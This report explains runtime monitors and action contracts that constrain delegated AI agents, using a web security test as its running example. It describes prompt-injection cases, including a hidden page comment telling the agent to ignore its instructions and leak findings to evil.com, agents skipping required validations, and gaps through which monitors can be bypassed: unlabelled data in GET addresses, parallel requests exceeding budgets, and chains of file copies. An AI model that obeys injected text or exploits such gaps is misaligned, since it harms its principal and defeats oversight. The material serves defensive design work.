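# Runtime Monitors for Delegated AI Agents: What an Action Contract Can and Cannot Guarantee

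## What a runtime monitor for an AI agent is

A runtime monitor for an AI agent is a program that stands between the agent and everything the agent can act on. It checks each action against a set of written rules before the action takes effect, then allows or denies it. The rules come from the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Rules written in a form that a program can evaluate make up a *contract*. A study for the US Air Force set out the idea of a runtime monitor in 1972, computer scientists worked out much of the theory between 1985 and 2005, and several research groups applied it to AI agents in 2026.

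The running example in this report comes from *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026). A security firm sends an agent to look for weaknesses in a client's web infrastructure. The agent may test every subdomain of example.com, but only with GET and HEAD requests, which fetch a page or its headers. It may not touch local files or start other programs. It may make at most 10,000 requests and send its reports only to the firm's dashboard.

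### The agent loop and the trouble with delegation

A large language model predicts what comes next in a given text. An agent is such a model running in a loop. The model proposes an action by writing a *tool call*, which has a fixed format. An ordinary program, called the runtime, carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to propose the next call, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

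In the web test, the first proposal might be a GET request for the list of users at api.example.com. The model cannot send that request itself, so the runtime sends it. The runtime also reads files, runs shell commands and makes payments for the model. Each of these actions is an *effect*, something the agent does to the world outside itself. Because effects pass through the runtime, a monitor can check them there.

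Many deployments have no such check. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines "skills", the bundles of instructions, scripts and tools that vendors ship for agents. A skill's documentation usually contains limits in plain language, such as "confirm before deleting" or "do not leak private data", and the runtime relies on the agent to follow them.

That trust can fail simply because the agent makes a mistake. In one run analysed by Li and colleagues, an agent processing dashcam video had to validate every intermediate result before using it. It estimated the camera's motion, skipped the validation, and used the estimate to mark moving objects. Each call was valid on its own, and the final file passed its format check. Li and colleagues confirmed rule violations in 34 of 216 runs of real skill bundles, counting only violations their tool caught.

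It can also fail because of something the agent reads. The loop puts web pages and emails into the same text as the principal's instructions, so the model may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a page, which is called *prompt injection*. Li and colleagues cite cases in which it extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce without the user clicking on anything. An agent may also serve someone else from the start, because an attacker planted a hidden behaviour in the model or because the model only pretends to share the principal's aims.

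Making the agent more cautious would not solve this problem, because the web test consists of attacks. An exploit attempt that the client ordered against api.example.com would be a break-in if aimed at a stranger's server. A model's general reluctance to attack things does not distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the principal authorised.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force had a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write programs to reach data he had no right to. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described an expert panel's solution, the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The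 list is like a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check has no check to fear.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
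- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

He then applied them to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken in.

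An AI agent is much like the malicious user: it has legitimate access, it composes its own actions, and nobody can guarantee that it will act as intended. The same requirements therefore apply. The second is now usually called *complete mediation*, which means that every effect of the kinds the contract covers must go through the monitor before it happens, and cannot happen if the monitor denies it. Because the monitor must be small, a language model makes a poor reference monitor. David and colleagues allow a second model to check whether an action looks dangerous, but they treat such checks as bypassable and base no guarantee on them.

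### Why the monitor can ignore intent

Suppose that during the web test, a page at api.example.com contains a hidden comment with orders for the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and send all discovered vulnerabilities to evil.com. The model complies and proposes a GET request to evil.com with the findings in the URL.

The monitor receives an *event*, a record of one attempted effect. The event holds the effect's class (here, network), its parameters (destination, port, method and so on), the time, and the agent's identity. The monitor denies this request because evil.com is outside the permitted targets, even though GET is a permitted method. It would make the same decision whether the agent was fooled by the comment, mistyped an address, or was working for a competitor, because all three would produce the same event. In the formal model of David and colleagues, the decision depends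 on the event, the events already allowed, and the contract, not on anything inside the agent.

A *trace* is a finite sequence of events. The *proposed trace* is what the agent attempts, and the *realised trace* is what the monitor lets happen. In the worked example, the agent proposes six requests. The monitor lets it fetch the user list, check the login page, and request an admin page, which returns a redirect to admin.example-corp.com. It then stops the agent from following the redirect because example-corp.com is a different domain, from submitting an attack to the login form because the request uses POST, and from contacting evil.com because that destination is not allowed. The realised trace therefore contains only the first three requests, and it complies with the contract although the proposed trace does not. Denied requests are not part of the realised trace, so they don't count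 towards the limit of 10,000 requests.

Ignoring intent cuts both ways, of course. If a harmful request matches the contract on every recorded parameter, the monitor allows it.

### Safety and liveness

Monitors handle some rules well and others not at all, and the distinction comes from work on concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) started from an informal distinction between rules that forbid a "bad thing" and rules that require a "good thing", and gave the second kind an exact definition to go with that of the first.

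A *safety property* is a rule for which every violation is visible in some finite initial part of the trace, and nothing later in the trace can repair it. For example, the rule "at most 10,000 requests" is broken as soon as the agent sends request 10,001, and nothing the agent does later can undo that.

A *liveness property* can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far, so there is never a moment when a monitor can detect a violation. One example is "every vulnerability the agent finds eventually reaches the dashboard". If a finding is still unreported after 9,000 requests, the agent could still report it later. A monitor that can only deny actions also cannot make the agent write a report.

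Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The client in the example wants a test that stays within bounds (safety) and reports what it finds (liveness). The monitor can enforce the bounds, but someone has to ensure the reporting by other means, such as a check at the end. The system of Li and colleagues does this for obligations that depend on a later step, checking them after the run, when it can no longer prevent a violation.

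### Soundness and transparency

Write Run(*P*) for the realised trace that a monitor produces from a proposed trace *P*. A good monitor has two properties, and Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines both for monitors that must decide before an irreversible tool call:

- *Soundness*: for every *P*, Run(*P*) complies with the contract. No violation ever happens.
- *Transparency*: for every *P* that already complies, Run(*P*) = *P*. The monitor leaves a well-behaved agent alone.

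A monitor that denies every action is sound, because its realised trace is always empty and an empty trace breaks no rule in the web-test contract. It is not transparent, because it blocks even a single request to api.example.com that complies with the contract. A monitor that allows everything is transparent but not sound. Less extreme cases occur in practice. For example, a monitor that cuts the agent off at 5,000 requests is sound for a budget of 10,000, but the client gets only half a test. The claim that a product "blocks all violations" therefore leaves open whether it also blocks permitted actions.

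Soundness and transparency together don't fully determine how a monitor responds to a proposed violation, because transparency covers only agents that never propose one. After the attempt to reach evil.com, one monitor might shut the agent down while another drops that request and lets the agent continue. Both monitors can be sound and transparent, but with the first, the client loses the rest of the test instead of a single request.

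### From security automata to agent contracts

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave the first general account of what such monitors can enforce. Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, and he showed that they can enforce only safety properties. He specified such rules with *security automata*, small machines that change state as they read the program's steps. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state meaning "no file read yet", where sending is allowed. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send a message.

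Schneider pointed out that the converse fails, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor of this type. A rule that the agent must report each finding within an hour is a safety property, because once the hour has passed without a report, the breach can't be undone. But the monitor can't enforce this rule, since it can only stop the agent and time passes regardless. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

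*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gave the monitor the power to suppress a program's actions and insert others, which lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton holds the payment back, waits for the confirmation, and then releases both. He shows that this does not work for an agent's tool calls if the monitor must decide on each call before it executes. If the monitor allows a payment, the payment is irrevocable and the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it might be blocking one that would have been confirmed. Waiting is also awkward in an agent loop, because the model normally needs the result of one call before it proposes the next.

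Work from 2026 builds on this. Ray asks which rules an agent monitor can enforce. Li and colleagues translate the limits that skills state in plain language into rules over whole traces, so the monitor can detect that a validation was skipped several steps earlier. David and colleagues define a contract language covering targets, permitted actions, budgets and disclosure, and prove that a monitor enforcing such a contract is sound.

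### What a machine-checked proof is

A proof that the monitor works covers every possible trace, including those no attacker has thought of. Hiring people to attack the monitor can't provide the same assurance, as Anderson explained in 1972. When the Air Force's "tiger teams" broke into its systems, they revealed flaws, but if a team had failed, the security of the system would still have been unknown.

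Proofs written by people contain mistakes, though, and a *machine-checked proof* guards against them. People write the definitions, the theorem and each step of the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant verifies every step. David and colleagues use Lean 4, in which a small core program, the kernel, does the final checking and rejects the proof if a step does not follow. Their central theorem states that, for every finite proposed trace, the realised trace satisfies the contract. The agent's only role in the theorem is to supply the proposed trace, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent behaves.

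Lean checks that the theorem follows from the definitions. It does not check that a monitor running on a company's server matches those definitions, or that every network request passes through it. David and colleagues supply a formal model but no working monitor. Whoever builds one has to rely on its *trusted base*, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. David and colleagues list these as the monitor's code, the points where it intercepts effects, and the contract. The approach is attractive because the language model is not on the list. But because the contract is trusted, if the firm writes a scope that includes a stranger's server, the monitor will let the agent attack that server even though every theorem still holds.

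## Writing the contract

In the web test, the contract starts as an engagement letter in which the client states what the security firm may do. In David and colleagues' example, the letter sets all the limits on targets, methods, local actions, requests and reports in five short sentences. A human tester could work from that letter and phone the client whenever something was unclear, but the monitor has to decide each request immediately, so the firm must settle the unclear cases when it writes the contract.

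### Event classes and fields

The contract's author first chooses which kinds of effect the monitor will recognise. David and colleagues use three *event classes* for the web test: network, file system and program execution. File system actions and program execution need classes even though the letter bans both, because the monitor can only deny what it can recognise. Web-testing agents also tend to run local tools and save intermediate results, so another client might permit some of these actions.

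Each class has its own fields:

- A network event holds the destination (an IP address or a domain name), the port, the transport protocol, the HTTP method and a size in bytes. The method can be empty, since not all traffic is HTTP.
- A file event holds the path and the type of access: read, write or execute.
- An execution event holds the program's arguments and its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program file.

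Every event also carries the time and the agent's identity.

A contract can only distinguish between actions if their recorded fields differ. The network event has no field for the page, so the contract cannot treat api.example.com/users and api.example.com/admin differently. If fetching one page deletes a user, the client can't exclude just that page from the test until someone adds a field for the page. Execution events have a similar problem. A hash reliably identifies the Python interpreter, but a rule that permits the interpreter by hash alone also permits any Python script the agent writes. More fields allow finer rules, but the firm then has to trust more code to fill them in correctly.

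The classes an action contract needs depend on the job. David and colleagues sketch an audit of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The scope is a list of smart contract addresses, the agent is limited to read-only calls except on one test contract, and the budget is 0.1 ETH in transaction fees.

### The eight components

David and colleagues define a contract as a tuple, a fixed list of eight parts:

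*C* = ⟨*S*, *E*_allow, *E*_forbid, *B*, *D*, Res, cost, flows⟩

| Component | Input | Output | In the web test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, scope | a target | yes or no | yes for the hosts and ports that *.example.com stands for |
| *E*_allow, allowed effects | an event class and its fields | yes or no | yes for network events that use TCP and GET or HEAD |
| *E*_forbid, forbidden effects | an event class and its fields | yes or no | yes for all file and execution events |
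| *B*, budget | a resource | a whole number | 10,000 for requests |
| *D*, disclosure rule | a kind of data and a destination | yes or no | yes for vulnerability reports to the dashboard |
| Res, tracked resources | none (a fixed list) | none | requests |
| cost, cost function | a resource and an event | a whole number | 1 for every event |
| flows, declared flows | an event | pairs of data kind and destination | for example, (vulnerability report, dashboard) |

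The scope defines where the agent may act, based on an event's *target*, which is the host and port of a network event, the path of a file event, or the hash of an execution event. The rules for allowed and forbidden effects define what the agent may do, and they can use all the fields of the event's class. Since the destination is one of those fields, an author can write a rule that covers both the action and its destination, for example by allowing POST requests to a single host.

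An effect is permitted only if it is in scope, matches an allowed effect, and matches no forbidden effect. In the web test the forbidden effects are redundant, because files and programs are already out of scope and no rule allows them. But if a colleague later widens both the scope and the allowed effects too far, the ban on files and programs will still apply.

Three components deal with quantities. The budget sets the limits, the cost function gives the amount each event uses, and the list of tracked resources determines which limits the monitor checks. An author who wants to cap traffic at 50 million bytes must change all three. If she sets the budget and the cost function but forgets to add bytes to the list, the monitor never checks the new limit.

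Controlling disclosure takes both labels and a rule, because an event doesn't contain the message itself. Other software, such as the tool that sends reports, has to label the event with the kind of data being sent and its destination. The disclosure rule then approves or rejects each pair of data type and destination. Events without labels pass, so if the agent puts its findings into the address of a GET request to api.example.com and nothing labels them, the disclosure rule allows the request. The function that produces the labels processes one event at a time, so if a file is sensitive only because of something the agent did earlier, the labelling software must keep track of that.

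### Filling the gaps in the letter

The word "subdomains" causes the most trouble. DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, lets one name be an alias for another. The client may have set up static.example.com as an alias for a content delivery company's server, and the client's permission to attack its own machines probably doesn't cover that server. Another subdomain might resolve to a private address such as 10.0.0.5, which could lead the agent into an internal network.

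David and colleagues handle both cases by compiling the pattern *.example.com into a list of addresses and ports before enforcement starts. The compiler follows aliases according to a fixed policy and rejects private or reserved addresses unless the author has listed them as exceptions. It keeps the result for a stated interval, so that an attacker cannot get a new target into scope just by changing the address behind a name. If an address changes, someone has to compile the scope again.

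The author must still choose the alias policy. She must also choose the ports, which the letter doesn't mention. If she lists only port 443, the usual one for encrypted web traffic, the agent will never find a forgotten login page on port 8443. Shared servers also need care, because a content delivery company can serve many customers from one address. If the scope admits that address and the event records nothing more specific, the agent can reach the other customers' sites.

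Redirects don't need their own rule, because the monitor checks each hop as a new request. This works only if each hop reaches the monitor as a separate event. Many web libraries follow a chain of redirects inside a single call, so the firm would have to make sure the monitor receives each hop.

Pages also load scripts, style sheets and images from other companies' servers. The current contract denies those requests, so the agent may test a page that doesn't work properly. David and colleagues suggest adding a list of approved supporting hosts to the scope under stricter rules, such as GET and HEAD only, no reports, and no requests that carry credentials. The network event has no field for credentials, so the last rule would have to rely on declared flows.

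The contract's author also has to decide what counts as one request. To fetch a page, the agent's computer may look up the domain name, open a TCP connection, negotiate encryption with TLS, and only then send the GET request. David and colleagues count only the GET request and treat the earlier steps as preparation. An author could count each step as an event, but she would then need rules to allow the extra steps, and the budget would limit steps instead of GET requests. If every fetch opened a new connection and each step used one unit, 10,000 units would cover only 2,500 pages.

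A limit on bytes is harder to enforce than a limit on requests, because the monitor must decide before the server has answered. The size field can hold the size of the request or a cautious amount reserved in advance. To count the actual response, the contract's author needs a separate accounting event afterwards, and by then the data has already arrived. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes the same difficulty with tokens, the units of text in which model providers measure usage. The number of tokens is known only when a model call has finished, so a single call can exceed the budget and the monitor can only prevent the next one. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

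Clients often restrict testing to certain hours, and the core model has no component for that. Events carry a time, but neither the scope nor the rules for allowed and forbidden effects use it. David and colleagues leave time windows and rate limits to extensions. The cost function does take the whole event as input, though, so the contract's author can define a resource called "out-of-hours requests", assign one unit to each event outside the agreed hours, and set the budget to zero. A limit of 100 requests in any 60 seconds is much more awkward to express because totals never decrease. It would take a separate budget for every possible 60-second window, or about 600,000 budgets for a week-long test.

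The example contract's disclosure rule also permits the agent to send vulnerability reports to the dashboard, but the monitor would probably deny every report under the contract's network rules. The dashboard belongs to the security firm, so its address is presumably not a subdomain of example.com, and an upload would normally use POST. To fix this, the contract's author would have to add the dashboard to the scope, allow POST for that host only, and decide whether uploads count towards the 10,000 requests.

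### Other forms of contract

The eight-part tuple contains only limits, so an agent that does nothing complies with it. It also doesn't define when the job is finished. Several other designs from 2026 add parts to fill these gaps.

Ye and Tan were concerned with agents that don't stop. They cite a system of four research agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required outputs, the skills the agent may use, resource limits, a duration, success criteria, and conditions that end the contract. A contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, so the principal always has a definite point at which to release the remaining resources and close the log.

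In an experiment with 70 programming problems, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The contract's limits cut the pair's token use by 90%, but the pair solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without a contract. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but a sample of 70 could easily miss a real loss of that size. The success criteria are harder to apply than the limits. One of Ye and Tan's examples requires a code reviewer to identify 80% of the issues correctly, and nobody can measure this during a real review without already having a list of all the issues.

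*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) focuses on how the agent behaves during a session. Its contracts contain preconditions that must hold before the agent starts, invariants on the agent's state at every step, and governance rules on each action. Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. The agent must never break a hard constraint, such as a spending limit, but it may break a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within *k* steps. A recovery mechanism maps each soft violation to a series of corrective actions, or leaves it to a human if none is available.

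Recovery makes long sessions more manageable. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step. Its chance of complying at all of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The calculation assumes that violations are independent, and it applies only to harm that the agent can undo. The agent can rewrite a rude email draft, for example, but it can't retrieve a vulnerability report it has already sent to evil.com.

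His definition of compliance is also weaker than soundness. It requires the agent to keep all the hard rules throughout a session with probability at least *p*, and he suggests 0.99 or more for safety-critical uses. At 0.99, the agent could still break a hard rule in one session in a hundred. Some of his invariants, including the one about tone, depend on the meaning of text, so checking them requires a judge that can make mistakes.

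*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) lets the contract's author describe what must stay true instead of which actions to permit. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every instant: the agent commits at most €2,000 including fees, discloses the passport only to the consulate, and books only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract's goal is that the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. A trusted program called the Airlock holds €300 for the agency. It pays the agency when the agent proves that the goal holds, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

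Each tool call must come with a formal proof that the clauses will still hold, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The contract's author therefore doesn't need to foresee every situation. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car, where it is easy to define a crash but hard to list every case in which braking or steering would cause one. In the travel contract, nobody has to set a limit for each payment, because the agent can divide the €2,000 in any way as long as it can prove that the total stays within that amount.

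The goal is useful for obligations that a monitor cannot enforce. In the web test, a monitor can't force the agent to write reports, but the client could withhold the firm's fee until the dashboard has one for every subdomain. However, someone has to supply accurate formal models of all the tools, and the agent has to find the proofs, which may take a lot of searching. Questions that no formula can answer, such as how good a hotel is, go to an "expert" that both parties choose in advance, for example a particular language model with a particular prompt. The contract treats the expert's verdict as true even if it is wrong.

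Designs also differ in how much of the past a rule can use. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) shows why this matters with an agent that runs shell commands. The agent uploads a harmless status report to api.github.com, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the same file again. Both uploads use the same command, but the monitor should allow only the one before the copy.

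Cedar, a language for access rules, evaluates each request in isolation, so it cannot tell the two uploads apart. Dogwood, which extends Cedar, lets rules refer to earlier events within a time window, by default up to 24 hours. A rule's author can use it to forbid uploads of any file that the agent copied from the inventory. But if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file first, the author needs another rule, and a longer chain of copies needs yet another. With three kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 120 patterns (3 + 9 + 27 + 81), and a chain of five still gets through. A single broader rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless ones.

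Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, attaches a sensitivity label to each file. Copying a file copies its label, so a single rule that permits uploads only of public files works however many times a file has been copied. In the eight-part tuple, only the budgets depend on earlier events, so a firm that wanted this protection would have to track the labels outside the tuple and supply them through the declared flows.

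### Authoring errors

None of these designs protects a principal from a badly written contract. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms.

Mistakes are easy to make, even in published definitions. Ye and Tan count a resource limit as satisfied while consumption is at or below the budget, but they declare the contract violated as soon as consumption reaches the budget. An agent with a budget of 10,000 requests would therefore violate its contract by sending its 10,000th request, which the limit allows. David and colleagues' budget clause correctly allows that request.

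The default determines what happens when a contract's author forgets something. In the web test, the monitor denies any host that the author left out, and someone will probably notice because the agent can't do its work. The policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for their experiments does the opposite. It allows any action that no rule covers, and it treats a file as public and trusted unless a labelling rule covers it. This is convenient for coding agents, which may touch thousands of ordinary files. But if the author forgets to label a customer database, the monitor will let the agent upload it.

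That policy has 24 rules. Seven control the handling of secret and untrusted data, six protect system files, ten govern network traffic, and one restricts administrator privileges. Sistla and colleagues started with a policy that a language model proposed from descriptions of the environments and a set of safety goals. They ran the policy on recorded agent sessions from their benchmarks to find rules that needed improvement, and checked in Lean whether it satisfied their safety requirements. The model then revised the policy, and they repeated the process until the policy met the requirements and no longer blocked too many harmless sessions. For comparison, they note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took the security community around five years to develop.

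The seven safety requirements are *invariants*, statements that must hold after any sequence of permitted actions. They are easier to review than the rules. One requires that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context, so the policy needs a rule against reading secret files and another against receiving secret data from a server. If the author wrote only the file rule, the proof would fail, and a search for counterexamples could find a sequence in which the agent fetches a secret over the network. The check can't detect a missing label, because the invariant covers only data *labelled* secret. It would still hold if the customer database were wrongly marked as public.

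Each task also requires rewriting part of the contract. Sistla and colleagues kept the 24 rules fixed but set the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts from each task's description. They made an exception when a task required the agent to write to a protected folder. They didn't use the attack descriptions to make these changes. But they used benchmark sessions to refine the rules and don't mention holding out a separate set for the final test, so a firm with new tasks should expect more false alarms than they report.

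In the core model of David and colleagues, the contract stays fixed for the whole engagement, so mistakes in it are hard to correct partway through. Suppose the client confirms that it also owns example-corp.com and asks the firm to test the admin page there. The firm would have to start a new engagement with a wider scope. The request count would restart at zero, so the total could exceed the original budget unless someone remembered to lower the new one. As future work, David and colleagues propose contract updates that take effect only with evidence a machine can check, such as the principal's signature.

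## Deciding whether a proposed action is admissible

The monitor must apply the firm's contract to each request as it arrives. David and colleagues define a five-clause test for the eight-part contract. The test usually takes only a few comparisons. Rules about what influenced an action, or about the order of steps, need additional mechanisms, and three systems from 2026 each provide a different kind.

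### The five clauses

Write *e* for the proposed event, τ (the Greek letter tau) for the realised trace so far, and *C* for the contract. The event is admissible, in symbols Adm(*e*, τ, *C*), if it meets all of these clauses:

1. Scope: *S* admits the event's target.
2. Allowed: the event's class and fields match *E*_allow.
3. Not forbidden: they do not match *E*_forbid.
4. Budget: for every resource *r* in Res, the cost of *e* plus the cost of all events in τ is at most *B*(*r*).
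5. Disclosure: *D* permits every pair of data kind and destination in flows(*e*).

If the event passes, the monitor allows the effect and adds the event to τ. Otherwise it blocks the effect, leaves τ unchanged and returns a reason. Only the budget clause uses τ, so the other four return the same result for the same event at any point in the test. For example, a request to evil.com fails the scope clause no matter how many requests the agent has already made.

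Here are the six requests from the web test, with the cost already in τ when each one arrives:

| Proposed request | Past cost | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| GET the user list at api.example.com | 0 | none |
| HEAD on the login page at login.example.com | 1 | none |
| GET the admin page at api.example.com | 2 | none |
| GET admin.example-corp.com, after the redirect | 3 | scope |
| POST an attack to the login form at api.example.com | 3 | allowed |
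| GET evil.com with the findings in the address | 3 | scope, and disclosure if a tool has labelled the findings |

The POST request passes the third clause because the contract's list of forbidden effects contains only file and program events. It still fails because no rule allows POST. If the contract's author later allows POST for uploads without limiting it to the dashboard's host, the attack on the login form will pass all five clauses.

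Labels also affect which clauses the request to evil.com fails. It fails the scope clause with or without a label, but it fails the disclosure clause only if a tool labels it as carrying a vulnerability report. Even then, a monitor that stops at the first failed clause would log only "out of scope", and whoever reads the log would not learn that the agent had tried to leak its findings. Evaluating all five clauses is therefore worthwhile even after one has failed.

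### Reaching the limit

In the web test every event costs one unit, so near the limit the budget clause works out as follows:

- Request 9,999: 9,998 + 1 = 9,999, which is within 10,000. The monitor allows it.
- Request 10,000: 9,999 + 1 = 10,000, which is exactly the limit. The monitor allows it.
- Request 10,001: 10,000 + 1 = 10,001, which is over the limit. The monitor denies it.

Costs are never negative, so the total never falls and every later request fails too.

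When requests can use different amounts of a budget, as with a byte limit, a denial doesn't mean that the agent has to stop, because a smaller request may still fit. In David and colleagues' worked trace, the first three requests have sizes of 1,024, 512 and 256 bytes, or 1,792 in total. Under a limit of 2,000 bytes, another request of 256 bytes would bring the total to 2,048 and be denied, but a request of 200 bytes would bring it to 1,992 and pass.

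The monitor counts the events that reach it and does not use any tally the agent keeps. If the limit is 10,000 requests and the trace already holds 9,995, a tool call that fetches ten pages produces ten events, which the monitor tests one by one. It allows the first five and blocks the last five, so the tool must be able to handle receiving only half the pages it requested.

### When the test always gives an answer

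A monitor that sometimes runs forever on a request would be useless, so the test has to be *decidable*: some program must answer it correctly, in finite time, on every input. David and colleagues give sufficient conditions:

- The four yes-or-no components (*S*, *E*_allow, *E*_forbid and *D*) are each decidable.
- The list of tracked resources is finite.
- The budget, cost and flow functions are computable, which means that a program can work out their value for any input. The flow function must return a finite list.

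Under these conditions, the test has a finite number of steps, and each one finishes. The monitor evaluates three predicates, computes one sum and makes one comparison per resource, and looks up each declared flow.

The web test meets the conditions easily. The compiled scope is a list of addresses and ports, the rule for allowed effects compares two fields with fixed values, and there is one resource. A clause such as "no request that would annoy the client" would not meet them, because nobody has a program that decides it. Rules like this one, which depend on meaning, need a fallible judge. Measuring resource use by the size of the server's reply would not meet the conditions either, because the monitor has to decide before the reply arrives.

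### What a check costs

Computer scientists describe costs with the notation O(*n*), which means that the work grows at most in proportion to *n*. Let |Res| be the number of tracked resources, |τ| the number of events in the trace, and *m* the number of flows declared for the proposed event. David and colleagues derive two bounds:

- From scratch, the monitor adds up all past costs for each resource and then looks up each flow. This takes O(|Res|·|τ| + *m*) steps.
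- With a running total for each resource, it needs only one addition and one comparison per resource, which takes O(|Res| + *m*) steps.

To check request 10,000 from scratch, the monitor adds up 9,999 past costs. Checking every request in the web test this way takes 49,995,000 additions, while keeping running totals takes 10,000. A computer can do either quickly, but for an agent that runs for months and produces a million events, checking from scratch would take about 500 billion additions.

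A monitor that keeps running totals must save them or be able to rebuild them from the log. If it loses them in a crash and restarts at zero, the agent gets its full budget again.

The bounds also count each predicate and function as one step, and they cover only the work done after the monitor has a finished event. Before that, other software has to parse the request, put names and paths into a standard form, and work out which flows to declare. For an execution event, it also has to hash the program file, which takes longer for larger files. Someone must also have compiled the domain pattern into addresses, which requires name lookups over the network. These steps could easily take longer than evaluating the five clauses. The bounds show that the contract won't slow the agent down much, but they are a poor guide to the delay a user would notice.

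### Two requests at once

The formal monitor receives one event at a time and tests it against the trace left by the previous event, but real agents often send several requests in parallel. David and colleagues do not work through this case, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose the monitor runs as two parallel workers and has recorded 9,999 requests. The agent sends two more at the same moment. The first worker reads the total, finds that a total of 10,000 is within the limit, and allows its request. Before the first worker records that request, the second worker also reads 9,999 and allows the other one. The client's servers receive 10,001 requests, although each worker applied the budget clause correctly to the total it read.

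The problem may not appear in the log. If each worker writes back the total it calculated, both write 10,000 and one request is not counted. This can happen at any point in the test, not just near the limit, so the true number of requests could be far above 10,000.

The solution is to make checking and recording one indivisible step. A worker can lock the total while it checks and updates it, or use a database operation that adds one only if the result stays within the limit. The worker must update the total before sending the request, so a request that the network drops still uses a unit. This matches the formal model, where every allowed event joins the trace. The lock shouldn't cause much delay because the check takes few steps. Collisions become more likely when several agents share a budget.

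### Rules about what influenced an action

The five-clause test treats an email the same way regardless of what the agent read before writing it, unless other software has put the right labels on the event. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor whose rules can refer to everything that may have influenced an action.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, then reads a confidential file and tries to send an email outside the company. An outside email that depended only on the vendor's document would leak nothing, and the user might have wanted to send a confidential file. The combination suggests an attack, so the rule blocks any email to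 an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and confidential data.

FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Further rules define the two labels. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. HasSecret works the same way, starting from sensitive data. Because the definitions refer to themselves, the labels pass along a chain of dependencies of any length. In Dogwood, a rule's author would have to write a separate pattern for each length.

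The example has seven events, numbered 0 to 6. Event 3 is the vendor's document, event 5 is the content of the confidential file, and event 6 is the attempted email, which depends on both. To decide about the email, the Datalog engine applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. In simplified form:

1. Event 3 is untrusted input, so it is tainted. Event 5 is sensitive, so it has the secret label.
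2. Event 6 depends on both events, so it gets both labels.
3. Event 6 is also an external send, so the engine derives Deny for it and FORGE blocks the email.

This process must end because the rules only add facts about events that already exist. With seven events and two labels, there can be at most 14 label facts. For a fixed set of rules, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of facts, such as its square or cube.

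Rules can also depend on the absence of a fact, for example "deny this call if it has no approval". The engine derives every approval it can before checking whether one is missing, so a later step can't overturn the answer. Palumbo and colleagues also let rules call outside functions, including classifiers, but such rules are only as reliable as the functions they call.

If the engine derives both Allow and Deny for an action, Deny takes precedence. If it derives neither, it applies a default that the deployer has to choose. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the median check took less than a millisecond.

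FORGE can't determine which parts of its input a language model used, so the graph conservatively treats each message from the model as depending on everything in the history the model received. Once the vendor's document and the confidential file are both in that history, the rule blocks every later email to an outsider, even a harmless one. In the web test, a similar rule would prevent the agent from reporting anything if it counted the dashboard as an outside recipient, because every finding is sensitive and comes from untrusted pages on the client's site.

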